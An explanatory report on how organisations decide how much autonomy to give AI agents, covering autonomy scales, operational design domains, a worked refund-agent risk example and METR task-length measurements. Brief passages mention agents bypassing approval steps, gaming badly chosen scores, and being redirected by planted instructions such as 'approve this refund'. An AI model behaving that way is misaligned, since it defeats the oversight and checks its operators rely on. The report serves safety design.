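# Deciding Whether a Task Is Suitable for an Autonomous AI System

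## What a suitability test decides

A suitability test is a procedure for deciding how much autonomy an organisation may grant an artificial intelligence (AI) system, meaning how far the system may act without human approval. The decision depends on the task, the environment in which the system would carry it out, and the class of system. Engineers have faced versions of this decision since at least 1951, when a group of psychologists tried to divide the work of air traffic control between people and machines. It arises again with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) that plan a series of steps and carry them out through tools such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment system.

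The class of system should be one of the test's inputs because different classes fail in different ways. A fixed program applies written rules and fails on cases its programmers left out. A narrow predictor learns one kind of judgement from past cases and fails when new cases differ from them. A language-model agent can handle a much wider range of requests, but its mistakes are harder to foresee.

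Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day, averaging $60 each. It is considering having a language-model agent read each customer's message, look up the order, check it against the returns policy, and then pay or refuse the refund. In trials, the agent decides 2% of requests wrongly, which would mean 20 wrong decisions a day. The example is invented but realistic, and the shop's choice has five possible answers.

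| Decision | What happens to a refund request |
|---|---|
| No use | A clerk or a fixed program handles it |
| Advice only | The agent recommends an answer; a clerk decides and makes any payment |
| Action after approval | The agent prepares the payment; the money moves once a clerk confirms |
| Action under observation | The agent pays at once; a clerk watches the payments and can stop them |
| Unsupervised action | The agent pays at once and nobody watches, though an accountant may look later |

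Different parts of a job can get different answers. The shop might let the agent look up orders unsupervised but require a clerk's approval before any money is paid out.

### Ability, autonomy and authority

The shop learns from the trial whether the agent can do the work, but not whether it should be allowed to do it alone. If the shop's clerks also get 2% of requests wrong, the agent is as capable as they are, but the shop would still want to know how quickly the agent's errors would accumulate, who would notice them, and whether the money could be recovered.

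How capable an agent is and how autonomously it operates are separate questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, points out that a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a fairly weak one can run by itself on simple, well-scoped work. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It acknowledges that capability and environment influence autonomy, but argues that developers can still choose how much autonomy to give an agent when both are fixed.

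Authority is separate from autonomy. It is what a system is able and permitted to change, however closely someone supervises it. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, treats both as design choices rather than inherent properties of a system. In his example, a robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy because it picks its own route around the room, and low authority because it can affect very little. A personal digital assistant with access to its owner's accounts needs far more scrutiny.

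The Knight essay gives a clearer pair of examples, though it uses "agency" for roughly what authority means here. One agent can only call a calculator, but it runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums with nobody watching, so it has high autonomy and very low authority. Another agent has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback before continuing, so it has high authority and low autonomy.

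The shop can adjust these two things separately. It could let the agent assess every request unsupervised but give it no access to the payment system. Or it could connect the agent to the payment system and require a clerk to approve each payment. The second arrangement is riskier than it looks because its safety depends on the approval step. If the agent finds a way to pay without asking, or the clerk stops reading what he approves, the agent can make payments that nobody has checked. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) describes delegating authority to automated systems as primarily an organisational problem. That seems only partly right, because a manager can set the agent's payment limit, but enforcing it depends on the software.

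### From Fitts's list to levels of autonomy

Early work on dividing labour between people and machines dealt almost entirely with ability. The 1951 air traffic report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts contained 11 statements about which tasks each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and forceful control, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

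Some of this is now out of date, as Fitts and his co-authors expected. They warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future." Databases now store and recall more information than any person could, and trained models recognise many patterns of light and sound.

Taken literally, the list means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Critics have attacked that rule for decades. Some argued that many functions suit either people or machines, so the allocation could shift from moment to moment. The human-factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, since each new piece of automation changes what the people around it have to do. De Winter and Dodou defend the list because they think it captures the main regularity of automation, that a function goes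 to the machine when the machine performs it better. But they explicitly defend it as a theory that explains allocations engineers have already made, not as a guide to new ones, and they grant that it leaves out safety. A rule that compares performance but ignores the consequences of mistakes cannot serve as a suitability test.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) asked how a person and a computer should share control of a teleoperator, which is a remotely controlled vehicle or arm. Their scale has ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. Most of the argument is still about the middle levels, where the computer either proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves, or acts and then reports what it did.

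Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a high level of both. He rejects the single scale, on which each increase in automation reduces human control. In the shop's payment system, the agent could handle every routine refund while a clerk sets the limits and keeps a working stop button.

The Knight essay returns to a single scale, but builds it around what the user does. It has five roles:

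- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares both planning and execution with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant leaves planning and execution to the agent, which asks for expertise and preferences along the way.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs credentials, or reaches a consequential action, meaning one whose failure costs people, property or rights more than a trivial correction.
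- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

These roles do not exactly match the five decisions in the table. The scale starts with an agent already in use, so it has no place for "no use". At the top, the observer role covers two situations that a suitability test has to separate. The agent acts under observation if a clerk reads the logs while payments go out, but it is unsupervised if nobody opens them until the end of the quarter, even though the off-switch exists in both cases. The essay notes a difficulty with the approver role, which is that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The shop therefore has good reason to list such actions in advance instead of leaving this to the agent.

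The essay describes its levels without prescribing one for each task, though it suggests where some of them fit. It considers the operator's role well suited to high-stakes expert work and the approver's role ideal where there are many low-stakes decisions. It sets a higher bar for the observer's role, which it considers best justified where the agent works in a closed environment with no effect on the outside world, or where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

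It is uncertain how far anyone can turn such hints into a method, and Sheridan himself came to doubt that it could be done. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as arguing that a science of dividing functions between humans and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that design will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. If he is right, a suitability test can still set the questions someone must answer before deciding, but the decision itself will require judgement.

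### What makes an environment structured

Many of those questions concern the environment. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* advises designers to begin by specifying the measure of performance, the environment, the means of acting and the means of sensing. Design is easier when the environment is more restricted, and whether it is physical or digital matters little. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt can rely on constant lighting, familiar parts and two actions, accept or reject. A program that gathers news from the internet and sells advertising beside it faces far more variety, even though it is purely software.

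Textbooks divide this difference into several properties, which lecture slides from the University of Waterloo list as pairs. Five matter most here, and the refund agent's position on them is mixed.

- Visible or partly hidden: can the agent work out the relevant state of the world from what it receives? It can see the order record. It cannot see whether the vase arrived broken. (Textbooks call a visible environment "fully observable", which is different from observability in the sense of what human overseers can see of the agent.)
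- Deterministic or random: does an action in a given state always have the same result? A payment instruction nearly always produces a payment, but a refusal may produce silence, an angry review or a lawsuit.
- Static or changing: does the world hold still while the agent works? A customer may dispute the charge with the bank while the agent is still reading the complaint.
- One-off or sequential: does a decision affect later ones? Refunds look independent of each other until customers discover which story gets them paid.
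- Known or unknown rules: does the designer know what the agent's actions lead to? The shop wrote the returns policy, but it may not know how its payment provider treats a sudden rise in refunds.

An environment is structured to the extent that it falls on the first side of each pair. The textbook chapter *Designing Agents* notes that people can engineer many environments to make them simpler for agents, as they do in factories. This sometimes lets a designer prove that an agent will stay out of dangerous situations, but the proof depends on the designer's model of the surroundings being accurate. A car-painting robot works perfectly on the part it was designed for, but would not detect that a different one had arrived. Similarly, the refund shop could replace free-text complaints with a form that offers six reasons for a return, which would simplify the agent's task but prevent it from detecting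 a complaint that fits none of them.

The task also needs defined inputs, a list of permitted actions and a stated criterion of success. The criterion is usually the hardest of these to set. Russell and Norvig describe a cleaning agent that is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up and can maximise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Similarly, a refund agent scored on how fast it closes complaints could score well by refunding everyone who complains.

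A task's structure doesn't determine how bad a mistake would be. *Designing Agents* treats that as the next question, to ask once the task is well defined. The conveyor belt robot has two actions and ideal lighting whether the belt carries biscuits or brake discs, but a wrong "accept" means a broken biscuit in one case and possibly a fatal crash in the other. Structure makes errors rarer and easier to count, but it doesn't make any single error less harmful.

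### Risk and the four prerequisites

Risk combines the likelihood of a failure with its severity, meaning how bad the outcome is if the failure occurs; IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, uses the same definition. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If wrong decisions involve requests of average size, and each one puts the full amount in the wrong hands, the refund agent's expected daily loss is

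1,000 requests × 0.02 × $60 = $1,200,

or $438,000 over a year. Part of that falls on the shop, which pays people it should have refused, and part on customers whom it wrongly turns away.

However, expected loss doesn't show how severe a single failure could be. A software fault that occurs once a year on average and costs $438,000 each time also has an expected loss of $1,200 a day. The shop can budget for losing $1,200 every day, but it might not survive losing $438,000 in an afternoon. The average also doesn't show who bears the errors. If the agent has misread one clause of the policy, most of the 20 daily mistakes could fall on customers who bought the same product. A suitability test therefore has to assess severity separately, and a low error rate should not offset an intolerable worst case.

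Four prerequisites for granting the agent autonomy follow from this. Verification means that someone can check whether an output is correct without relying on the agent, for instance by comparing the refund with the price on the original order. Observability means that overseers can tell what the agent is doing and whether it is failing. Reversibility concerns whether the shop can undo an action's effects, how fast and at what cost. Bounded consequences means that losses have a limit that holds even if the agent behaves wrongly, such as a daily cap that the payment system enforces.

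The 2% figure applies to the kinds of request in the trial. The shop can rely on it only within a stated operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the designers built the system to work properly.

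## Defining the conditions in which the system may operate

Engineers first used operational design domains for automated driving. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that they are needed because a system that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city roads or in bad weather. A claim that the system is safe therefore means little unless it specifies where and when the system will operate.

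Engineers of a car that can drive itself on motorways have to list the conditions that affect its driving, set a range for each, and show that their tests cover those ranges. The car then has to detect when conditions are moving outside those ranges and reach a safe state.

### Listing the conditions and setting their ranges

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a table format from a driving standard. The table sorts conditions into fixed scenery, the environment (such as weather and radio links), and moving elements, which include the vehicle itself. Each line includes or excludes a condition. A short version for the car might look like this.

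| Group | Include or exclude | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Include | Road type | Motorway with separate carriageways |
| Scenery | Exclude | Roadworks | Any |
| Environment | Include | Visibility | At least 50 m |
| Environment | Exclude | Snow or ice | Any |
| Moving elements | Include | The car's own speed | 0 to 100 km/h |

If an excluded condition holds, nobody may start the system, and if it is already running, someone or something must switch it off. By convention, a condition missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system. This is convenient but risky, because if nobody thought of low sun shining into the camera, the table allows the car to drive in those conditions. Werner and colleagues therefore require developers to check the assumption afterwards.

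Engineers can't always set the ranges one at a time. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, separate the list of parameters and their ranges from the relations between parameters, such as the way a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. For the motorway car, the important relation is between speed and visibility. If the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², its stopping distance in metres from a speed of *v* metres per second is

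*v* × 1 + *v*² / (2 × 5).

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the stopping distance is 105 m. Each limit in the table looks reasonable alone, but together they let the car travel at 100 km/h when it can see only 50 m ahead, so it would hit a stationary lorry in its path. The domain needs a further rule that lowers the maximum speed as visibility falls, to about 64 km/h at 50 m.

### Showing that tests cover the domain

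The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that they have verified a learned component across all the relevant conditions in which it might operate. Stefani and co-authors (2026) argue that current practice falls short of this, because a domain is often just a list, while safety-critical systems depend on many parameters at once.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly as conditions are added. If the motorway car's engineers divide each condition, such as visibility, into five bands, six conditions produce 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations and ten produce almost ten million. Engineers can drop combinations that cannot occur and test most heavily where a mistake would be worst, but they then have to defend those choices.

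They can also divide the domain into small parts, each with its own limits on the parameters that matter for safety. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes this approach from the car industry, in which engineers tie each part to particular validation tests. This shows the carmaker which parts of the domain have no tests, though it doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

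### Detecting an exit and falling back

The car can measure its speed directly, but it has to infer visibility from its camera images, and fog degrades those images just when the estimate matters. In its guidance, EASA asks for both monitoring of the domain's parameters and detection of "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning data unlike the model's training data.

Checking for unfamiliar inputs and checking that the car is within its domain catch different problems. A lorry with a huge photograph of a beach on its back doors is a strange input on a permitted road. A fast main road with farm crossings may look exactly like a motorway to the camera, but it lies outside the domain, and the car needs a map to detect that. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that detecting an unfamiliar input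 doesn't establish whether the world is still in the state for which the safety guarantees hold.

Warnings also have to come early enough to act on. A car at 100 km/h covers 278 m in ten seconds, so if the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a warning at the edge of a fog bank comes too late. Christensen and colleagues suggest graded warning zones, so that a system can reduce its functions or alert an operator before it reaches the boundary.

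Bensalem and colleagues list three possible fallbacks: restricting the plan, handing over to a person, and entering a "minimal risk condition", a state in which the system can remain with as little danger as possible. The motorway car might slow down, then ask the driver to take over, and pull onto the hard shoulder if nobody responds. Stopping in the traffic lane would be a poor fallback, because a stationary car in fog is itself a hazard.

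The fallback also has to work outside the domain, because the car will need it there. A carmaker that tests only inside the domain has not tested its fallback properly. Werner and colleagues ask developers to write out scenarios in which the system is already outside the conditions it was designed for.

### The whole system and its learned component

In aviation, EASA's non-binding guidance, a concept paper of March 2024, uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which a whole system should work. It uses "operational design domain" for the conditions in which the part containing the machine-learning model should work. Car engineers, by contrast, use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle.

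The system and its component have separate domains because the component may receive information about the world in a different form. The motorway car's domain includes a minimum visibility in metres. The neural network that finds other vehicles in the car's camera images receives only pixels, so its domain has to set limits on brightness, contrast and blur. EASA expects developers to trace the component's parameters to the system's wherever they correspond.

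Suppose the carmaker later raises the speed limit from 100 to 120 km/h, and the extra vibration blurs the images. Engineers who have linked speed to blur will know which tests to repeat. Without that link, the car's documents may permit a speed at which nobody has tested the network, even though each document looks correct on its own.

EASA allows the component's range to be narrower than the system's if the model performs well enough in only part of the system's domain. In exceptional cases, the component's range can also be wider, because training on a broader range of data may improve the model.

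Werner and colleagues examine a real collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. But the component that recommends climbing or descending uses the difference in altitude between two aircraft, so it receives the same altitude input for a pair at 20,000 and 20,500 feet as for a pair at 40,000 and 40,500. A data set could cover every altitude in the system's domain and still contain hardly any pairs 500 feet apart, which are among the cases the component is meant to handle.

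Their table for the component adds a column for how often different values should occur. An estimate of a model's performance assumes that the data in use follow the same distribution as the development data. If engineers tested the motorway car mostly at noon, its average error rate may not apply to a fleet that drives mostly at dusk, even if dusk is within the permitted range.

This guidance is still developing. The 2024 paper covers only models that stop learning before approval, and it excludes systems that act with little or no human oversight. EASA (2026) reports that it published a proposed third issue in June 2026. It also suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including "What should the system not be used for?"

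### Deriving a domain from data

Experts usually write the domain by hand, which is hard when many conditions interact. The method of Christensen and colleagues starts instead from records of the conditions in which a system has operated. For the motorway car, each record would be a point with coordinates such as speed, visibility and rainfall. The method scores how close a new condition is to each record, from 1 at the record itself down towards 0 far away, and combines the scores into one "affinity":

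affinity = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ),

where *a*₁ is the closeness to the first record, and so on. If a condition scores 0.6 for one record, 0.5 for another and 0 for the rest, its affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold.

Developers choose how often they will tolerate wrongly excluding a valid condition, then use held-back records to set the threshold accordingly. Each record's influence reaches further where other records are nearby, which fills small gaps, while an isolated record has little reach. If developers also have examples of conditions they know are unacceptable, the method shrinks the influence of records near those examples until the affinity there falls below a set limit.

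A simpler approach is to draw the tightest boundary around all the records that never bends inward, but this also encloses any gap in the middle of the data. Christensen and colleagues tested this on aircraft data by removing the records from one region. The simple boundary wrongly accepted 54.7% of points from the missing region, while their method accepted 4.2%. That fell to 0.55% when they also gave their method points from the region marked as excluded.

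They also tested the method on invented domains whose true shape they knew. On the two-dimensional ones, it was nearly as accurate as the best of several established statistical methods. Its main advantage may be consistency rather than accuracy. The same records always produce the same domain, whatever order they arrive in, which makes the result easier for a regulator to reproduce.

The larger test used 622,110 records for the vertical part of a collision-avoidance system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Over 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with a threshold that allowed for 10% wrongful exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the valid points in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal case. The 10% applies to new records that resemble the old ones, whereas the test points were spread over large parts of the domain that had no records.

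A car with a domain like that would often hand control back unnecessarily. That is annoying, but usually less serious than driving on in conditions it can't handle.

The more serious problem is that conditions can be common in the data without being safe. If drivers in the carmaker's fleet habitually do 100 km/h in thick fog, the method will include that combination in the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they haven't tested how the method performs with mislabelled records or with conditions that change between development and use. They offer the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. The method may be most useful for checking the domain the experts defined, since any difference between the two domains deserves a closer look.

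### Domains for language-model systems

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that general-purpose AI models should have operational design domains too. She argues that nobody can properly assess a model's risks without one, because the model has too many possible uses. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. Her proposed domain covers the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake.

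Bensalem and colleagues extend the idea to language-model agents. Their conditions still include the physical surroundings, the state of the sensors, and context such as the time of day. They add governance, meaning who has authorised what and which policies apply where, and social context, such as privacy and restricted roles. A separate check establishes whether the person giving the instruction is authorised to give it.

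In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The software blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there, although the robot could physically enter. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still within the domain, as long as the robot stays below a certain speed. For tasks inside the domain, the software also sets an "autonomy envelope", which specifies the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may run before a checkpoint.

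*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) draws a similar boundary around an agent's knowledge, the tools it can use to change things, and the arrangements for verification and approval. For an agent that works only with software, such a boundary is probably more useful than any list of surroundings, because the list of tools is short and ordinary code can enforce it.

Text input is much harder to bound. The motorway car has instruments that give it some independent evidence about the fog. A customer who wants money tells the refund agent that a vase arrived broken, and the message would read the same if that were false. If a request belongs to the domain only when some fact outside the message is true, the agent cannot tell from the message alone whether it belongs.

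Coverage is difficult for a different reason, which is that sentences do not lie on a scale as visibility does. If the car brakes correctly at visibilities of 60 m and 70 m, its engineers have some grounds for expecting it to do so at 65 m. But "I did receive the parcel" and "I did not receive the parcel" differ by only one word and call for different decisions. Developers could convert each message into a list of numbers and apply the data-derived method, but messages with similar numbers can still have opposite meanings.

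A second model could judge whether each message is in the domain, but it would need an operational design domain of its own, which is why Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time, so testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses require. These are good reasons to base the domain as much as possible on facts that software can look up, rather than on the wording of a message.

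### A domain for the refund agent

The shop's domain could fit on one page.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Where the shop checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Logged in to the account that placed the order | Login record |
| Order | Placed within the past 30 days | Order record |
| Amount | Up to $200, and no more than the customer paid | Order record |
| Destination | The card that paid for the order | Payment system |
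| Policy | The version of the returns policy used in the trial | Policy file |
| Bank dispute | None open on this order | Payment provider |
| Reason | Missing, damaged, wrong or unwanted item | The agent's reading of the message |
| Injury or legal claim | None | The agent's reading of the message |

Software can check the first six conditions without relying on the agent. The last two are weaker because they depend on the agent's understanding of what the customer wrote.

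A customer writes that her $60 vase arrived broken and asks for a refund. She is logged in, she ordered it last week, and the amount and reason both fit the conditions. But two days ago she also asked her bank to reverse the charge. If the agent pays and the bank reverses the charge too, the shop will have refunded her twice, for a total of $120.

Her request is outside the domain, but her message looks like dozens of others in the trial, so a detector for unusual messages would miss it. Only the payment provider's records show the dispute, and they may be a day or two behind. The shop can reduce the risk by querying the provider just before each payment and holding the refund if the provider doesn't respond.

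The fallback is easier than the car's because a refund can wait. The agent leaves the money where it is, passes the case to a clerk, and tells the customer that a person will reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends that in high-stakes work an agent ask for clarification or abstain rather than risk a confident error. The advice is sensible but helps only when something prompts the agent to doubt its answer, and nothing in the message about the vase would do so.

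Even a few undetected requests from outside the domain can raise losses considerably. Suppose the checks miss 30 such requests among the 1,000 received each day, and the agent decides half of them wrongly. That adds 15 wrong decisions to the roughly 19 it makes on the other 970. At $60 per wrong decision, the expected daily loss rises from $1,200 to about $2,060, even though the trial's 2% error rate still holds inside the domain.

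## Matching the class of model to the task

Once the shop has written down its domain, it can ask whether a language-model agent is the right kind of system for it. Ordinary code can check six of the eight conditions in the shop's table, so the agent is useful only for interpreting what the customer wrote.

A class of system suits a task if the task provides what the class needs and the organisation can tolerate how it fails. Safety standards also sort AI technologies into classes, but they do so by how far established engineering methods can assure their safety. Four classes cover most cases when choosing a system.

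| Class | What it needs from the task | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Rules that people can write down | Applies a rule to a case its programmers never considered |
| Narrow trained predictor | Many past cases with the right answer attached, and new cases that resemble them | Gives a confident answer to a case unlike its training data |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | A numerical score and a safe place to practise | Raises the score in a way nobody wanted, or meets conditions it never practised in |
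| Language-model agent | Clear instructions, suitable tools and a way to check results | Varies from run to run, gives up early, or makes a plausible mistake |

*What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) explains the limits of fixed programs with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we "know more than we can tell". An experienced clerk may recognise a dishonest complaint without being able to explain how, so nobody can write the rule. Where people can write the rules, a fixed program's mistakes are the easiest to correct, because it always gives the same answer to the same request and a programmer can find the line responsible.

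A narrow predictor infers the rule from examples. The shop could train one on several years of complaints and the clerks' decisions about them, though the predictor would learn the clerks' mistakes along with their skill. If the shop started selling furniture, the predictor would still produce estimates for complaints about tables, even though it had been trained only on complaints about vases and lamps.

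In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns to favour actions that score well. Its policy is the resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning works best when software can compute the score quickly and often. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite a Google DeepMind system that, according to its developers, cut the cost of cooling a data centre by 40% compared with human engineers running the same centre. Refund decisions are much less suitable, because the score the shop cares about, whether customers come back, arrives months later, and the system would have to refuse some honest customers to learn the effect.

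A language-model agent needs neither complete rules nor a labelled history, but it fails in more varied ways. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models. The older model, GPT-4, kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures. The newer o1 did this in only 2 of 32, but abandoned the task too early in 16. An agent also reads untrusted text, and Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that instructions planted in such text can redirect the agent, whereas a line in a complaint saying "approve this refund" would have no effect on a fixed program.

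The classes overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and an agent trained that way can exploit a badly chosen score too. The shop could also combine the classes, using code to enforce the first six conditions, a predictor to flag likely fraud, and the agent to read the message and propose a decision. When the agent does less of the job, its failures can affect less of the job, which is a good reason to ask first whether a fixed workflow would be enough.

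### The "suitability for machine learning" rubric

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published criteria in *Science* for tasks suited to machine learning, aiming to predict how it would change jobs. Gizmodo reported at the time that their full rubric had 21 items, eight of which the article explained in more detail. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) notes that machine learning had succeeded mostly where systems could learn from very large amounts of carefully labelled data. Most of the criteria therefore describe what a narrow predictor needs, and several no longer apply to language models.

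| Criterion in 2017 | Does it still limit a language-model agent? |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Much less, because the agent can read and write ordinary text |
| Large digital data sets of inputs paired with correct outputs | Much less, because instructions and a few examples are often enough |
| Clear feedback, with definable goals and measures | Yes, both for training the agent and for finding its mistakes |
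| No long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense | Less with each generation of models |
| No need for a detailed explanation of the decision | Partly, because the agent can write an explanation, but it may not be the real reason |
| Tolerance for error | Yes |
| A relationship that doesn't change quickly | Partly, because the shop can put a new returns policy in the instructions without retraining the model |
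| No specialised dexterity, physical skill or mobility | Yes, for an agent that works only through software |

The 2018 paper extended the rubric to 23 statements. Crowd workers rated 2,069 work activities from a database of American occupations on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Occupations' scores ranged from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.9 for concierges and mechanical drafters. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. This supports deciding task by task, as the shop does when it treats looking up an order differently from paying a refund.

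Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the rubric covers technical feasibility but not legal, organisational or social factors. It also averages its ratings, which makes it a poor guide to granting autonomy. A task in which any mistake is unacceptable could score 1 for tolerance of error and 4 on the other 22 statements. Its average of 3.87 would still place it in the top quarter of activities for suitability, where the cut-off was 3.70.

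They also expected the rubric to need updating as machine learning advanced. A shop that applied it to refunds in 2018 might reasonably have concluded that a machine could sort complaints into categories but couldn't settle them. That verdict is now out of date, although the task hasn't changed. Favourable verdicts also go out of date. If the shop replaces a predictor with an agent, it can learn very little about how the agent will fail from its records of the predictor's errors. A suitability verdict should therefore specify the class of system it covers, and someone should review it whenever that class changes.

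### Measuring agents by the length of task they complete

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured what AI agents could do instead of having people judge it with a rubric. They defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps lasting between one and 30 seconds, 97 took from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were research problems of eight hours each. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, while a task of eight hours asks for a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to establish how long the tasks took, and the researchers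 estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

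A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources were limited, whether the problem was novel, and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones, particularly when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. However, performance improved over time at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

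This matters for the refund agent, whose task is short but messy in places. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses limitations that METR itself listed, including that software scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few have a penalty for mistakes. The shop's customers may be lying, and it may never recover a wrong payment. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far as a criticism of the measure itself, because it does track what agents can do on clean software problems. But it is reasonable to doubt that its results apply to a returns desk.

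### Current horizons and METR's warnings about them

By early 2026 the best models were approaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

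In November, METR published a further assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal was relaying a press report, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

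The new assessment also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. This is likely because reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

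METR warns that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can safely run alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the people METR timed resembled new hires or freelancers with little background knowledge, and experienced staff are often much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Horizons also vary greatly between fields.

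TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing software to run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, at about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 at OpenAI, whereas METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview four hours. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The comparison is rough because the models and counting methods differ, but a gap that large would matter to anyone using the chart to choose tasks for an agent.

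### From half the time to nearly every time

An unsupervised agent usually has to succeed far more than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter its tasks would need to be. Suppose the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If *T*₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

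*p* = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀).

Rearranging this gives the length of task it completes with probability *p*:

*t* = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

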